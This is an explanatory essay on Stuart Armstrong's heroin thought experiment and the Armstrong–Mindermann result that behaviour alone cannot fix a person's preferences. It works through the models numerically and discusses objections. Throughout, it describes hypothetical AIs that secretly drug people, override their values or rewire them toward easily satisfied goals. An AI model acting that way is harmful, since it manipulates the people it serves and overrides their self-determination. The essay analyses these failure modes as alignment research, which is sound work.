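# Armstrong's heroin example: why behaviour alone does not show what a person wants

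## The heroin example and the terms it needs

Armstrong's heroin example is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on what people want. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed it in 2016. It concerns a machine that watches a person to learn their preferences and then acts on its conclusions. Armstrong used it to argue that such a machine could predict everything a person does and still be wrong about what the person wants.

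In Armstrong's *Heroin model* (2016), an AI can either force heroin on a human or leave them alone. If the AI leaves them alone, the human makes a moderate effort to avoid heroin. If the AI forces it on them, the human desperately seeks out more. The AI can learn both facts before it acts. The question is what the human wants.

The human may want exactly what their behaviour suggests, which is no heroin if nobody has injected them and plenty of heroin if somebody has. People do have conditional preferences like this. A reader who commented on the post imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own very bad withdrawal symptoms. Nobody gains from the first dose, but anybody who has had it gains from the next, so it makes sense to avoid the drug before exposure and seek it afterwards. Another commenter replaced the heroin with socks. The AI gives the human a single sock and the human goes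 looking for a second one, which is an unobjectionable preference with the same structure.

Alternatively, the injection may have changed the person's behaviour without changing their values. They would still value a life without heroin, as they did before, but the drug would now drive their behaviour in the same way whatever they valued. Armstrong later called such cases overriding, meaning that the person's behaviour afterwards serves their own values badly.

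An AI deciding whether to inject the human needs to know which of these readings is right. If the preference is conditional, the human has a mild wish when left alone, which the AI can satisfy by doing nothing, and a strong wish once injected, which the heroin satisfies. An AI that values satisfying a strong wish over satisfying a mild one will inject the human. If the drug overrides the human's values, the injection makes them act against their only preference, and the AI should leave them alone. For somebody already injected, the first reading supports supplying more heroin and the second supports treatment.

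Armstrong wrote, "Getting better at predicting the human's actions doesn't make the AI better behaved"; in his example, more observation makes the AI behave worse. An AI that knows little about people, beyond a vague idea that they think heroin is bad, does not inject them with it. An AI that has learned how people react to the injection, and assumes that they act rationally, finds that only the conditional preference fits both halves of their behaviour, so it injects them. In the comments, Armstrong wrote that "you can't derive a wants from a did", adapting David Hume's rule that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is".

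### Inferring wants from behaviour

The AI in the story uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to infer which reward function the agent was pursuing. Armstrong modelled his AI on a cooperative variant, in which the machine tries to maximise the human's reward function while still unsure what that function is.

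Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, list several reasons to prefer working out a person's reward function to copying their behaviour. The designer may want the machine to do better than the person, to work in settings where nobody has watched the person act, or to be interpretable. A reward function is also usually much shorter to state than the behaviour it leads to. For example, a machine that only copies a commuter's steering can't find its way in a new town, but a machine given the commuter's goal of arriving quickly and unhurt can plan a new route.

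Inferring reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual assumption has been that the agent is rational and does whatever earns the most reward. Early methods, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 and by Pieter Abbeel and Ng in 2004, looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour most outperforms the alternatives. People do not always pick the best option, so most later work has assumed noisy rationality instead. In the method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its value. Such an agent usually chooses well, sometimes makes small mistakes, and almost never makes large ones. This assumption is convenient because random mistakes average out over enough observations.

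Human mistakes are often not random, and those mistakes do not average out over many observations. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, simulated agents in a small grid of vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and donut stores. Some agents were inconsistent over time, and a nearby donut store would divert them from their longer-term plans. An observer who allows only for random mistakes can dismiss one donut as an error, but after ten has little choice but to conclude that the agent likes donuts. The heroin example presents the same difficulty more clearly, because the injected human seeks the drug every time and random error cannot explain the behaviour.

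### Planner, reward and the person who never saves

Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism separates what a person values from how well they act on it, a distinction that is lost if we assume people are rational. For example, someone on a decent salary might tell friends every January that they will save money that year, but have an empty savings account every December.

The person's *policy* is a complete description of what they do in every situation. It covers paydays, sales and pay rises, as well as what they would do drunk, under threat or on drugs. This matters for the heroin example because the policy includes how the person behaves after the injection as well as how they behave without it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and so has nothing left to learn by watching. No real observer knows this much, but the assumption strengthens a negative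 result, because nobody can then object that the machine only needed more data.

A *reward function* scores outcomes or actions by how much the agent values them, and formally represents the agent's preferences. One candidate reward function for the non-saver gives high scores to restaurant meals this month and a score near zero to a comfortable retirement, while another gives a comfortable retirement the highest score.

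The *planner* is a map from reward functions to policies. For any reward function, it gives the policy this particular agent would follow if they had that reward function. All of the agent's rationality, mistakes and biases belong to the planner. A fully rational planner turns any reward function into the best policy for it. If a procrastinator wants a comfortable retirement, their planner turns that wish into a policy of putting off saving each month until the next.

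A planner and a reward function form a *compatible pair* if together they produce exactly the observed policy. The rational planner with the taste for restaurants is compatible with the empty account, and so is the procrastinator's planner with the wish for a comfortable retirement. The rational planner with the wish for a comfortable retirement is not, because that person would have savings by now. The empty account rules out that pair but neither reward function, since each is compatible with one of the planners.

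The January resolutions are part of the policy too, and a rational restaurant-lover who also enjoys looking prudent in front of friends would make the same ones, so they do not show whether the person wants to save. An observer who takes the resolutions as sincere must already assume that what people say in a calm moment is a better guide to their values than what they do on payday. This is a *normative assumption*. It favours one compatible pair over another, and nobody can learn it from behaviour, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and largely agree on them, which is presumably why nobody finds the non-saver puzzling. Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* (2018) gives the example that most people think a drunk person less rational than a sober one.

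Economists use a version of this shortcut when they apply Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, inferring people's preferences from their choices on the assumption that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann say this approximation is often acceptable but that economists can take it too far, because a person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

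The two readings of the heroin story are likewise compatible pairs, because each gives exactly the observed policy. One combines a fully rational planner with a reward function that values heroin if the person has been injected and values its absence if not. Armstrong calls this reward "twisted". The other combines a reward function that always assigns negative value to heroin with a planner that is rational until the injection and afterwards produces heroin-seeking whatever the reward function is.

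### Two older ambiguities

Researchers knew long before the heroin example that inverse reinforcement learning does not give a unique answer. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh sorted the known reasons into two groups, both fairly mild.

One is a matter of scale. Adding the same constant to every score in a reward function, or doubling every score, does not change the best course of action. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour which version a rational person has. The observer does not need to know, because a machine that maximises either version will do the same things, just as a thermostat works equally well in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

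The constant has to apply to the whole preference. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Heroin model* pointed out that one could subtract a large constant from only the part of a conditional preference that applies after the injection. The human would behave exactly as before, because the human does not decide whether the AI injects, but the AI's choice could change. Armstrong replied that utility functions need some normalisation before anyone compares them, and asked whether a procedure existed that would also work between two branches of the same function. This seems to be a gap in the 2016 argument as first stated. Even if the conditional reading is right, the AI needs an assumption beyond the human's behaviour to conclude that the human is better off in the injected branch.

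The other known ambiguity comes from observing a person in too few situations. If the non-saver's employer has no pension scheme, nobody can observe whether they would join one, and reward functions that differ only in how they value pension schemes will fit the evidence equally well. Observing the same person in more environments, ideally ones that work in many different ways, resolves this ambiguity.

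Neither remedy solves the heroin problem, which arises because the observer does not know how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann add this problem to Amin and Singh's list and consider it worse, because watching the agent in many tasks will not necessarily resolve it. Suppose the non-saver moves to a job with a pension scheme and never fills in the form. A person who does not care about retirement would leave the form blank, and so would a procrastinator who cares about it a lot. The two reward functions are also not rescaled copies of each other, and a financial adviser who acted on the wrong one would give bad advice.

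### Where the example comes from

Armstrong had argued that an AI which learns human preferences while also acting in the world can manipulate its own learning process. A conversation showed him that readers had not understood this, so he built the heroin model, a small formal case in which the AI treats the human's preferences as an unchangeable historical fact but still changes them in practice. GreaterWrong (2016), an alternative front end to the discussion site LessWrong, archives two copies of the post. The copy from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical alignment research, is dated 21 September 2016, and the LessWrong copy is dated 22 September.

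The same commenter who raised the point about constants also objected to the word "manipulation", on the grounds that the AI was causing the human to seek rewards, which is not the same as making the human's preferences easier to satisfy. Armstrong replied that replacing somebody's hard-to-satisfy preferences about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin does look like making them easier to satisfy. The commenter answered that heroin could also make them harder to satisfy, since an addict might demand twice as much of it as the AI could supply. The worry was partly about vocabulary. Most people who hear the term picture an AI that makes humans want things that are true anyway, such as a speed of light above walking pace, and the heroin model does not show that an AI would do that.

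The second version of the example appeared in *Rationality and overriding human preferences* (2017), which Armstrong's running index of his posts, *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015), dates to 20 October 2017. In this version, an AI can secretly inject someone with heroin. The person chooses to enjoy a massive feast if they haven't been injected, and chooses more heroin if they have. Armstrong had previously tracked a person's irrationality with what he called a "rationality module" and used a separate yes-or-no marker to record whether an AI had overridden their preferences. He was about to split the two ideas into different models when he noticed that the module could represent both, and could treat an override as a matter of degree. He soon renamed the module the "planner", and was using the new name by 5 November in *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* (2017), which cites heroin as his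 earlier example of an override before discussing brain surgery.

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, turned the wider argument into a theorem about planners and reward functions. They released it as a preprint in December 2017 and presented it in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, under the new title *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The preprint discusses overriding in an appendix, with drug injections, propaganda and coercive brain surgery as examples. The discussion starts with a much more ordinary case, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, observes them buying the products, and infers that they really like those products.

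In June 2018 Armstrong conceded that the general argument, with its "fully anti-rational" agents, felt abstract. Armstrong's *Poker example* (2018) presents a more realistic case, developed by Xavier O'Rourke, in which a player called Alice makes a decision to call or fold that fits more than one motive. Two further posts titled "Figuring out what Alice wants", both dated 17 July 2018 in the listing at GreaterWrong (2018), continue with her. Alice never takes heroin, and Armstrong calls the person in the heroin posts only "the human".

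## The two heroin models worked through

### The 2016 model

In the 2016 model, the AI either forces heroin on the human (F) or does not (~F). The human then does one of five things: strongly seeks out heroin, seeks it, stays indifferent, avoids it or strongly avoids it. These responses reveal what the human prefers but barely affect how well things go for them, so the AI scores only its own choice between F and ~F.

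The AI considers a list of utility functions, which serve as reward functions here. The five simple ones run from U(++), for a human who likes heroin a lot, through U(0), for one who does not care about it, to U(−−), for one who strongly dislikes it. Under U(−−), F scores −2 and ~F scores 2. Under the milder U(−), they score −1 and 1.

The rest are compound, with one attitude for each thing the AI might do. U(++,−) describes a human who strongly wants heroin if the AI has forced it on them and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. F scores 2, because the injected human strongly wants heroin and has it. ~F scores 1, because the human left alone mildly wants to avoid heroin and has avoided it. There are twenty-five combinations, but five repeat the simple functions. For example, U(+,+) is the same as U(+).

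*Heroin model* starts the AI off with a probability of 0.45 on each of U(−) and U(−−). Armstrong's reasons are that simple functions are likelier than compound ones and that the AI has a vague idea that people think heroin is bad. The other twenty-three functions share the remaining 0.1. Armstrong then makes the assumption most favourable to injecting, which is that the whole 0.1 belongs to U(++):

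F: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

~F: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

Even on that assumption the AI leaves the human alone.

Now suppose the AI learns how the human behaves before it decides. It also needs a map from utility functions to behaviour, which Armstrong calls μ and which plays the same role as a planner. The simplest μ makes the human rational, so that each utility function predicts exactly one response to F and one to ~F. A rational human with U(−) or U(−−) would keep avoiding heroin after the injection. This human doesn't, so the probabilities of both fall to zero. The probability of U(++) also falls to zero, because a rational human with that utility function would seek heroin even without the injection. Only U(++,−) predicts both responses, so its probability rises to 1, from less than half a per cent if the AI had spread the spare 0.1 evenly. F now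 scores 2 and ~F scores 1, so the AI gives the injection.

That decision depends on how strongly the human reacts. A human who sought heroin only moderately after an injection, and strongly avoided it otherwise, would have U(+,−−). This scores F at 1 and ~F at 2, so the same AI would not inject that human.

### The same behaviour under a different map

Armstrong argues that the AI has the wrong map. On the correct one, μ′, the injection makes the human seek heroin desperately whatever their utility function is, so the AI cannot learn what they value from this behaviour. Armstrong did not finish the calculation, but the post gives enough numbers to do so.

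The human's behaviour without the injection is still informative, because the uninjected human is rational under μ′. Moderate avoidance rules out U(−−), which would have produced strong avoidance. That leaves U(−), with a prior of 0.45, and the four compound functions with a mild dislike in the uninjected half, which together have a prior of at most 0.1. U(−) therefore has a probability of at least 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. If the AI spread the spare 0.1 evenly, the probability is about 96%.

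Every surviving function gives ~F a score of 1. F scores −1 under U(−), and even if the remaining 18% of the probability is all on U(++,−), the expected score of F is only about −0.45. The AI therefore refrains from injecting, and would inject only if the probability of U(++,−) rose above two thirds.

So the AI reaches opposite decisions from the same observations, depending on its map. Armstrong says that it cannot correct the map by observing behaviour, because some sufficiently complicated utility function will make any behaviour rational. This is right for an AI that is certain of its map, but less clear for one that starts out undecided. If such an AI gave the two maps equal odds, and used the same prior over utility functions with each, the observations would favour μ′ by at least 5.5 to 1, because a plain mild dislike of heroin had a much higher prior probability than the compound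 preference. But two specific explanations, a rational human with U(++,−) and an overridden human with U(−), both predict the observed behaviour with certainty, so observing it does not change the odds between them.

One commenter argued that rationality was irrelevant because heroin changes people's utility functions. On this view, the AI might as well have replaced the human with something easier to satisfy, like a rock, and avoiding heroin is not irrational unless you are already addicted. Armstrong agreed that it feels as though heroin replaces the human's utility function, but answered that the compound preference predicts the same behaviour.

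Another commenter asked why anyone would tell an AI that heroin is bad without also telling it that manipulation is bad. Armstrong answered that, according to the AI's own model, it is doing what the human's desires indicate and is not manipulating anybody. A ban on manipulation would help only if the AI could recognise the injection as manipulation, which would already require something like μ′.

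### Comparing life with and without the injection

The strongest objection in the comments is the point about constants, which a reader raised on the forum copy of *Heroin model*. The human never chooses between F and ~F, so even if they are perfectly rational, their behaviour does not show which situation they would rather be in.

With the post's numbers, subtracting 1,000 from the injected half of U(++,−) changes no prediction about the human. But F now scores −998 while ~F still scores 1, so the AI chooses ~F. The commenter concluded that the AI's behaviour was undefined, since it could as easily learn either function, depending on its prior. Armstrong's AI avoids this problem only because its list includes U(++,−), with fixed scores of 2 and 1, but not the shifted version.

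Two other examples from the comments show that the choice matters. The drug that only cures its own withdrawal has made its user's life worse, so the shifted function is right for that person. There is no reason to think that the gift of a single sock did any harm, so something like the original scores may be right in that case. An AI that applied the 2016 scores to both cases would hand out the harmful drug as well as the sock.

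In his reply, Armstrong left open whether any normalisation rule could put the two halves on a common scale. He maintained that, within a compound function, the AI chooses whichever half is easier to satisfy. The commenter accepted this but answered that adding a constant to a whole function requires no normalisation rule.

The commenter proposed handling the two halves by looking at what the human tries to bring about. Suppose some event X happens whenever the AI gives heroin, and the human can influence X. A rational human who is better off with the injection will try to make X happen, and one who is worse off will try to prevent it. If they do neither, the two situations are presumably about equally good for them, and the AI has no reason to prefer one.

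Armstrong explained that he had first set up the problem with reward signals, where the AI judges the size of a reward from how hard the human pursues it. If the human desperately sought heroin after the injection, that would be evidence that they stood to gain a lot. The commenter asked why it was not evidence that going without heroin had become very unpleasant. Armstrong called this "a good point", and it does seem to defeat the 2016 argument as he first stated it. A person also tries hard to escape a fire, but that effort does not show that lighting the fire would benefit them.

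However, the objection doesn't make the AI safe, because whatever the AI assumes about how the two situations compare may still favour injecting. The test with X would help with real people, most of whom would pull their arm away if they saw the needle coming. But the human in the 2016 version can't pull away, and in the 2017 version the AI injects in secret.

### The 2017 model: heroin or a feast

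The second model is smaller. The human's entire policy is to choose more heroin after a secret injection and a feast without one.

Armstrong considers three reward functions. *Pleasure* gives heroin 1 and the feast 1/3. *Enjoyment*, which Armstrong defines as pleasure that people would commonly judge to be genuine, gives heroin 0 and the feast 1/2. The *twisted* reward equals pleasure if the AI has injected the human and enjoyment otherwise.

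There are two planners. One is fully rational. The other, the override planner, is rational if there has been no injection, but after an injection it picks heroin whatever the reward function is. Armstrong's 2017 post describes the override planner as rational conditional on the injection. That must be a slip for "no injection", because in the same sentence the planner chooses heroin after every injection.

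With three reward functions and two planners there are six pairs to test against the policy.

| Planner | Reward | Choice if injected | Choice if not injected | Compatible? | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Pleasure | Heroin | Heroin | No | |
| Rational | Enjoyment | Feast | Feast | No | |
| Rational | Twisted | Heroin | Feast | Yes | Inject (1 against 1/2) |
| Override | Pleasure | Heroin | Heroin | No | |
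| Override | Enjoyment | Heroin | Feast | Yes | Not inject (1/2 against 0) |
| Override | Twisted | Heroin | Feast | Yes | Inject (1 against 1/2) |

Pleasure does not fit the human's behaviour under either planner, because a human who wanted pleasure would choose heroin over the feast even without an injection. Enjoyment does not fit under the rational planner, because a rational human who valued enjoyment would choose the feast even after being injected.

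In the last row, the injection takes away the human's control over their choice but happens to force on them exactly what their twisted reward function favours. Nobody is likely to believe this, but it shows that recognising the override is not enough to stop the AI. The AI injects whenever it believes in the twisted reward, whichever planner it pairs with that reward. In the 2016 model, the map μ′ was enough to protect the human only because the prior already favoured a simple dislike of heroin.

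The branch-comparison objection also applies to this model. If we subtract 0.6 from pleasure, heroin scores 0.4 and the feast about −0.27. An injected human with the twisted reward still prefers heroin to the feast, so the policy is unchanged. But the AI now compares 0.4 with 1/2 and does not inject. The recommendation to inject depends on Armstrong's common scale for pleasure and enjoyment, which the human's choices do not show.

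### The opioid-maximiser

Armstrong mentions in passing that one could also model humans as opioid-maximisers whose rationality fails when nobody injects them. This model pairs pleasure as the reward function with a reversed override planner, so that the human is rational after an injection and otherwise chooses the feast whatever they value. The pair produces exactly the observed policy. An injected human picks heroin because it scores 1 against the feast's 1/3, and an uninjected human picks the feast because the override forces that choice.

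On this reading, the human wants heroin, and some condition that sets in without the injection drives them to eat large meals instead. The AI should inject them, because that scores 1 and leaving them uninjected scores only 1/3. This seems absurd, but the model contains only two situations with a choice in each, and nothing marks the uninjected one as normal.

### An AI that is unsure

An AI might divide its probability between the two pairs instead of settling on one. Let *e* be the probability it gives to the twisted reward, and 1 − *e* the probability it gives to enjoyment combined with the override planner. Injecting then has an expected score of *e* × 1 + (1 − *e*) × 0, which is *e*. An uninjected human at a feast scores 1/2 under both reward functions, so not injecting has an expected score of 1/2. The AI injects if *e* is greater than 1/2.

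Watching the human cannot change *e*, because the observed behaviour has probability 1 under both hypotheses. An AI that starts with *e* at 0.6 will still have it at 0.6 after watching a thousand injected people choose heroin and a thousand uninjected people choose the feast. If the AI also gives some probability to the opioid-maximiser hypothesis, injecting becomes more attractive, because that hypothesis also favours it.

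The threshold of one half comes from the particular numbers in the example and from heroin being the AI's only means of changing the human. It is therefore less reassuring than it may sound, even though hardly anybody would design an AI that thought the twisted reward more likely than not. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) removes the restriction to heroin. In this version, the AI can leave a human alone or override them so that they perfectly pursue any reward function it chooses. It gives a small probability, ε, to the twisted reward, under which the human really values whatever the AI has made them pursue.

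If the human was already rational, leaving them alone earns the best score that their ordinary reward function allows. Overriding them earns ε times the best score on the new reward function, plus 1 − ε times the new behaviour's score on the old one. Suppose that the ordinary best is 0.5, and that the AI finds a new goal on which the human can score a perfect 1 while still scoring 0.499 on the old reward function. With ε at one per cent, overriding is worth about 0.504, so the AI overrides the human. Heroin is a poor tool for this AI because it destroys all the enjoyment the human would otherwise have had. The AI would look for a goal that is very easy to satisfy and lowers the old score by almost nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward makes up for a tiny probability.

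Armstrong had something similar in mind in 2016, when he told the commenter on the forum copy of *Heroin model* that heroin was only the first step. He said the AI's ultimate goal was wireheading, or taking control of whatever produces the human's apparent preferences. Once the human was on heroin, the AI could offer them more if they said that their true reward function was *r*. A rational human who needed the next dose would agree, whatever *r* the AI chose. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would have a visible flaw, because *r* and *r* minus 1,000 would still be indistinguishable. The 2017 appendix avoids the extreme form of that problem by keeping every reward between −1 and 1, but smaller shifts, like the 0.6 above, remain possible.

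### Override as regret

The appendix also defines an AI's action as overriding a human's reward function when it puts the human in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret by that function. The compatible pair stays the same, since it already covers the injected human, but the behaviour serves the reward less well. An informative advertisement that leads somebody to a product they value produces little regret, while a manipulative one that sells them something useless produces more. Armstrong and Mindermann do not specify how much regret counts as high.

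Armstrong measured regret in two slightly different ways. In the 2017 post, it is the gap between the best the human could do after the AI's action and what they actually do. In the appendix, it is the gap between the AI's best available action and the one it took, given how the human behaves after each. Both equal 1/2 for an injected human who values enjoyment, the first because the human could have chosen the feast but took heroin, and the second because they would have had the feast if the AI hadn't injected them.

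The two measures give different results for the twisted reward. If the AI leaves the human alone, they choose the feast, which is the best option open to them, so the first measure gives no regret. The second gives 1/2, because the AI could have injected them for a reward of 1. By the second measure, an AI that withholds heroin would therefore override this human as much as an AI that injects somebody who values enjoyment. The first measure seems safer here, because it only compares options that follow the same action by the AI, so adding a constant to one branch doesn't change it.

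Armstrong and Mindermann note that neither measure has a natural zero, so an AI that could make a human perfectly rational and does not do so also counts as overriding them. This affects everyone, since nobody is perfectly rational. For example, a procrastinator who wants a comfortable retirement but never saves has high regret by their own reward function while the AI does nothing. If the AI could rewire them into a diligent saver, both measures would treat leaving them alone as an override that rewiring would remove. The AI gains from the rewiring according to the human's ordinary values, so the problem does not depend on an improbable, twisted reward. Smitha Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot serving an irrational human should not obey them blindly, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their own result as the darker side of that argument.

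In 2017 Armstrong at first defended this consequence, arguing that an AI that knew what we wanted and watched us struggle would not be doing its job. He also suggested a different test: whether the human's behaviour would change if their reward function did. An incompetent person with different goals would do different things, all of them badly, whereas an overridden person would do the same thing regardless. By this test the procrastinator still controls their choices and the injected human does not, even in the odd case where the forced heroin happens to suit their reward function. But applying the test requires knowing what the same person would do with other values, and even complete knowledge of their actual behaviour only shows what they do with one set. The definition in the appendix uses regret instead of this test. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their formalism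 does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", which most procrastinators would presumably invoke if an AI offered to rewire them.

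## Why neither behaviour nor simplicity fixes preferences

### The three-button agent

Armstrong also posed the problem without the heroin models' single drug and handful of reward functions, details that might seem to cause it. This version appears in a post that LessWrong later reprinted in a series on learning human values. An agent can press two buttons, B0 and B1, and an outside observer can press a third, X. The agent presses B0 every turn until the observer presses X. It then presses B1 every turn until the observer presses X again, when it goes back to B0, and so on until it shuts off.

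The agent may want to press B0, in which case X overrides it, as coercive brain surgery would. It may have wanted to press B1 all along, in which case X frees it from a constraint, such as an annoying social obligation. Or X may change its taste, so that the agent enjoys whichever button it is currently pressing and is rational throughout. These explanations correspond, respectively, to three readings of the heroin story: the override planner with enjoyment, the opioid-maximiser, and the twisted reward. Even an observer who knows everything the agent will ever do cannot tell which explanation is correct.

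One reader asked why these reward functions were more natural than a constant reward or a reward for pressing any button. The agent's behaviour is optimal for both of these too, because it presses a button every turn and nothing it does could change a constant. Another reader thought the answer depended on evolutionary fitness, and that X has damaged the agent if pressing it makes the agent less fit. But that helps only if fitness measures what the agent wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann reject the idea that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

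### Every reward function fits every policy

Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. They add that any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function, which is true by definition.

So behaviour rules out some planners but no reward functions. A person who never saves might want a comfortable retirement, restaurant meals or a different career, and for each of these wishes, some planner would leave the person with no savings. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Using probabilities does not help either. To work out how likely the behaviour is under a given reward function, the observer has to average over planners, which requires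 a prior probability for each one.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no cautious course of action lets an AI do reasonably well whatever the person wants. For any course of action the AI takes, there is some reward function by which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

This is because every reward function has a negative. Suppose the best available action scores 1 by some reward function and the worst scores −1, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the AI's choice scores 0.4, its regret is 0.6. The same choice scores −0.4 by the negative of that function, where the best available score is also 1, so its regret is 1.4. The two regrets always add up to 2, so at least one must be 1 or more. This is a worst case over all reward functions, including many that nobody has ever held, so it shows only that the AI has no guarantee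 of doing well, not that it will probably do badly.

### Why simplicity looked like the answer

Machine learning has many results like this, known as No Free Lunch theorems, and researchers usually get around them by preferring simple explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, and a scientist draws the smooth one. The planner in the proof of Theorem 1 looks contrived, and Armstrong at first thought Occam's razor might rule it out.

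To test the idea, he and Mindermann needed to define simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million rolls of a die almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself will print them. Occam's razor then becomes the rule that shorter programs are more probable. In the usual version, each extra bit halves the probability.

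Program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible account of a human being and every other account takes pages to write. Switching between any two languages changes the length of the shortest program for an account by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages.

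They then look for very simple pairs that fit the policy. They call three of these degenerate because those pairs reproduce the behaviour without explaining it. A fourth is the sensible pair with its signs flipped.

| Planner | Reward function | What the person would be like | What an AI maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing | Anything, since every outcome scores the same |
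| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do | Whatever the person would have done |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do | Anything except what the person would have done |
| Sensible planner, reversed | Sensible reward, reversed | Wants the opposite of what they seem to want | Work against the person |

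The reversed planner responds to any reward function as the original planner would respond to the negative of that function. Given the negative of the sensible reward, it therefore acts as the original planner would with the sensible reward itself, which produces the observed policy.

The degenerate pairs take little more code than the sensible pair. Suppose the shortest program for the sensible pair is a billion bits long. Running it and applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. The indifferent pair then needs only an instruction to return the policy's action and ignore the reward, plus a reward that is always zero. The greedy pair needs a reward that returns 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 if it does not, plus a loop that tries each action and keeps the best. Each pair adds only a few lines to the original program. If a shorter program generates the policy, the degenerate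 pairs can use that instead.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

A language counts as reasonable if constructions like these never add more than a small number of bits, *c*. Proposition 7 is that in such a language the three degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the simplest compatible pair. The proof applies the constructions to that simplest pair. Proposition 8 is that the sign-flipped version of any compatible pair is within *c* bits of the original.

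Neither proposition shows that the sensible pair is any longer than the degenerate ones. It might be the simplest pair, with the degenerate pairs only slightly longer. Even a small difference would then matter, since an explanation twenty bits shorter than another is about a million times more probable. For simplicity to favour the degenerate pairs, the sensible pair has to be well above the minimum complexity. Conjecture 9 says that it is, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. They point out that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem.

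Their main argument is that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every human bias in every situation, whereas the degenerate pairs imply either no bias or the same bias everywhere. In one experiment, for example, people's offers for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about a choice puzzle when somebody argues with them. A sensible pair therefore seems to contain information about whoever is doing the judging, which is not in the policy. People have also studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

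Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. A measure that also counts running time seems to penalise the greedy pair, which runs the policy once for every available action. But it does not penalise the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but somebody could then combine two of them, using one in half of all situations and the other in the rest.

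Simplicity also does little to distinguish the two main readings of the heroin example. Both need a clause beginning "if injected", one in the reward function and the other in the planner, so their total lengths are roughly the same.

### Kokotajlo's reply

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this argument would discredit Occam's razor everywhere. Physicists explain the history of the universe by splitting it into initial conditions and laws, and that split has degenerate versions too. The universe might have begun as an empty void, with a single law that everything happens exactly as it did. Or the initial conditions might be the entire history, with laws that do nothing. Both descriptions are only slightly longer than the shortest correct physics, and they imply absurd answers to hypothetical questions. For example, if the only law is that history happens as it did,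 posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

Kokotajlo also disputed Conjecture 9, arguing that a sensible pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, just as the laws of physics may be complicated and still be the shortest account of what happens. If so, every degenerate pair has to contain the sensible pair in order to generate the policy, which makes it slightly longer. The extra information about biases does not show that the sensible pair is longer, because any method of generating the policy, including the shortest, contains information that the policy lacks.

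Armstrong agreed that the first half of the argument had much stronger formal support than the second. He defended the second half by comparing the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into only the first. The sensible pair yields both the policy and a detailed account of the person's biases, so it should be longer than a program for the policy alone. Kokotajlo answered that this assumed what was in dispute, because the biases might follow easily from the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong accepted that they might, but said somebody would have to show it, and that the failure to find such a derivation so far was evidence against it.

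Conjecture 9 is therefore still open, and Kokotajlo seems right that the paper's arguments for it are weak. The comparison with physics is less convincing. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the history of the universe shows the same laws acting on many different conditions, whereas a person's policy shows one planner acting on one reward function. To separate the two, an observer would have to see the same planner applied to other rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) tries something similar, but it relies on cases where someone already knows people's reward to learn how they behave.

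The sign-flipped pair is also a bigger problem for preferences than for physics. Kokotajlo objected that anyone could add two cancelling inversions to any theory. In physics this is harmless if the predictions stay the same. But an AI that adopts the sign-flipped pair predicts the person's behaviour perfectly and works against them. Occam's razor may favour the version without the extra minus signs, but perhaps only by a few bits.

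Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor was not enough, partly because the simplest account of a brain might not divide into a planner and a reward. People would then have to argue about which parts of the brain an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

### Can a few obvious constraints do the job?

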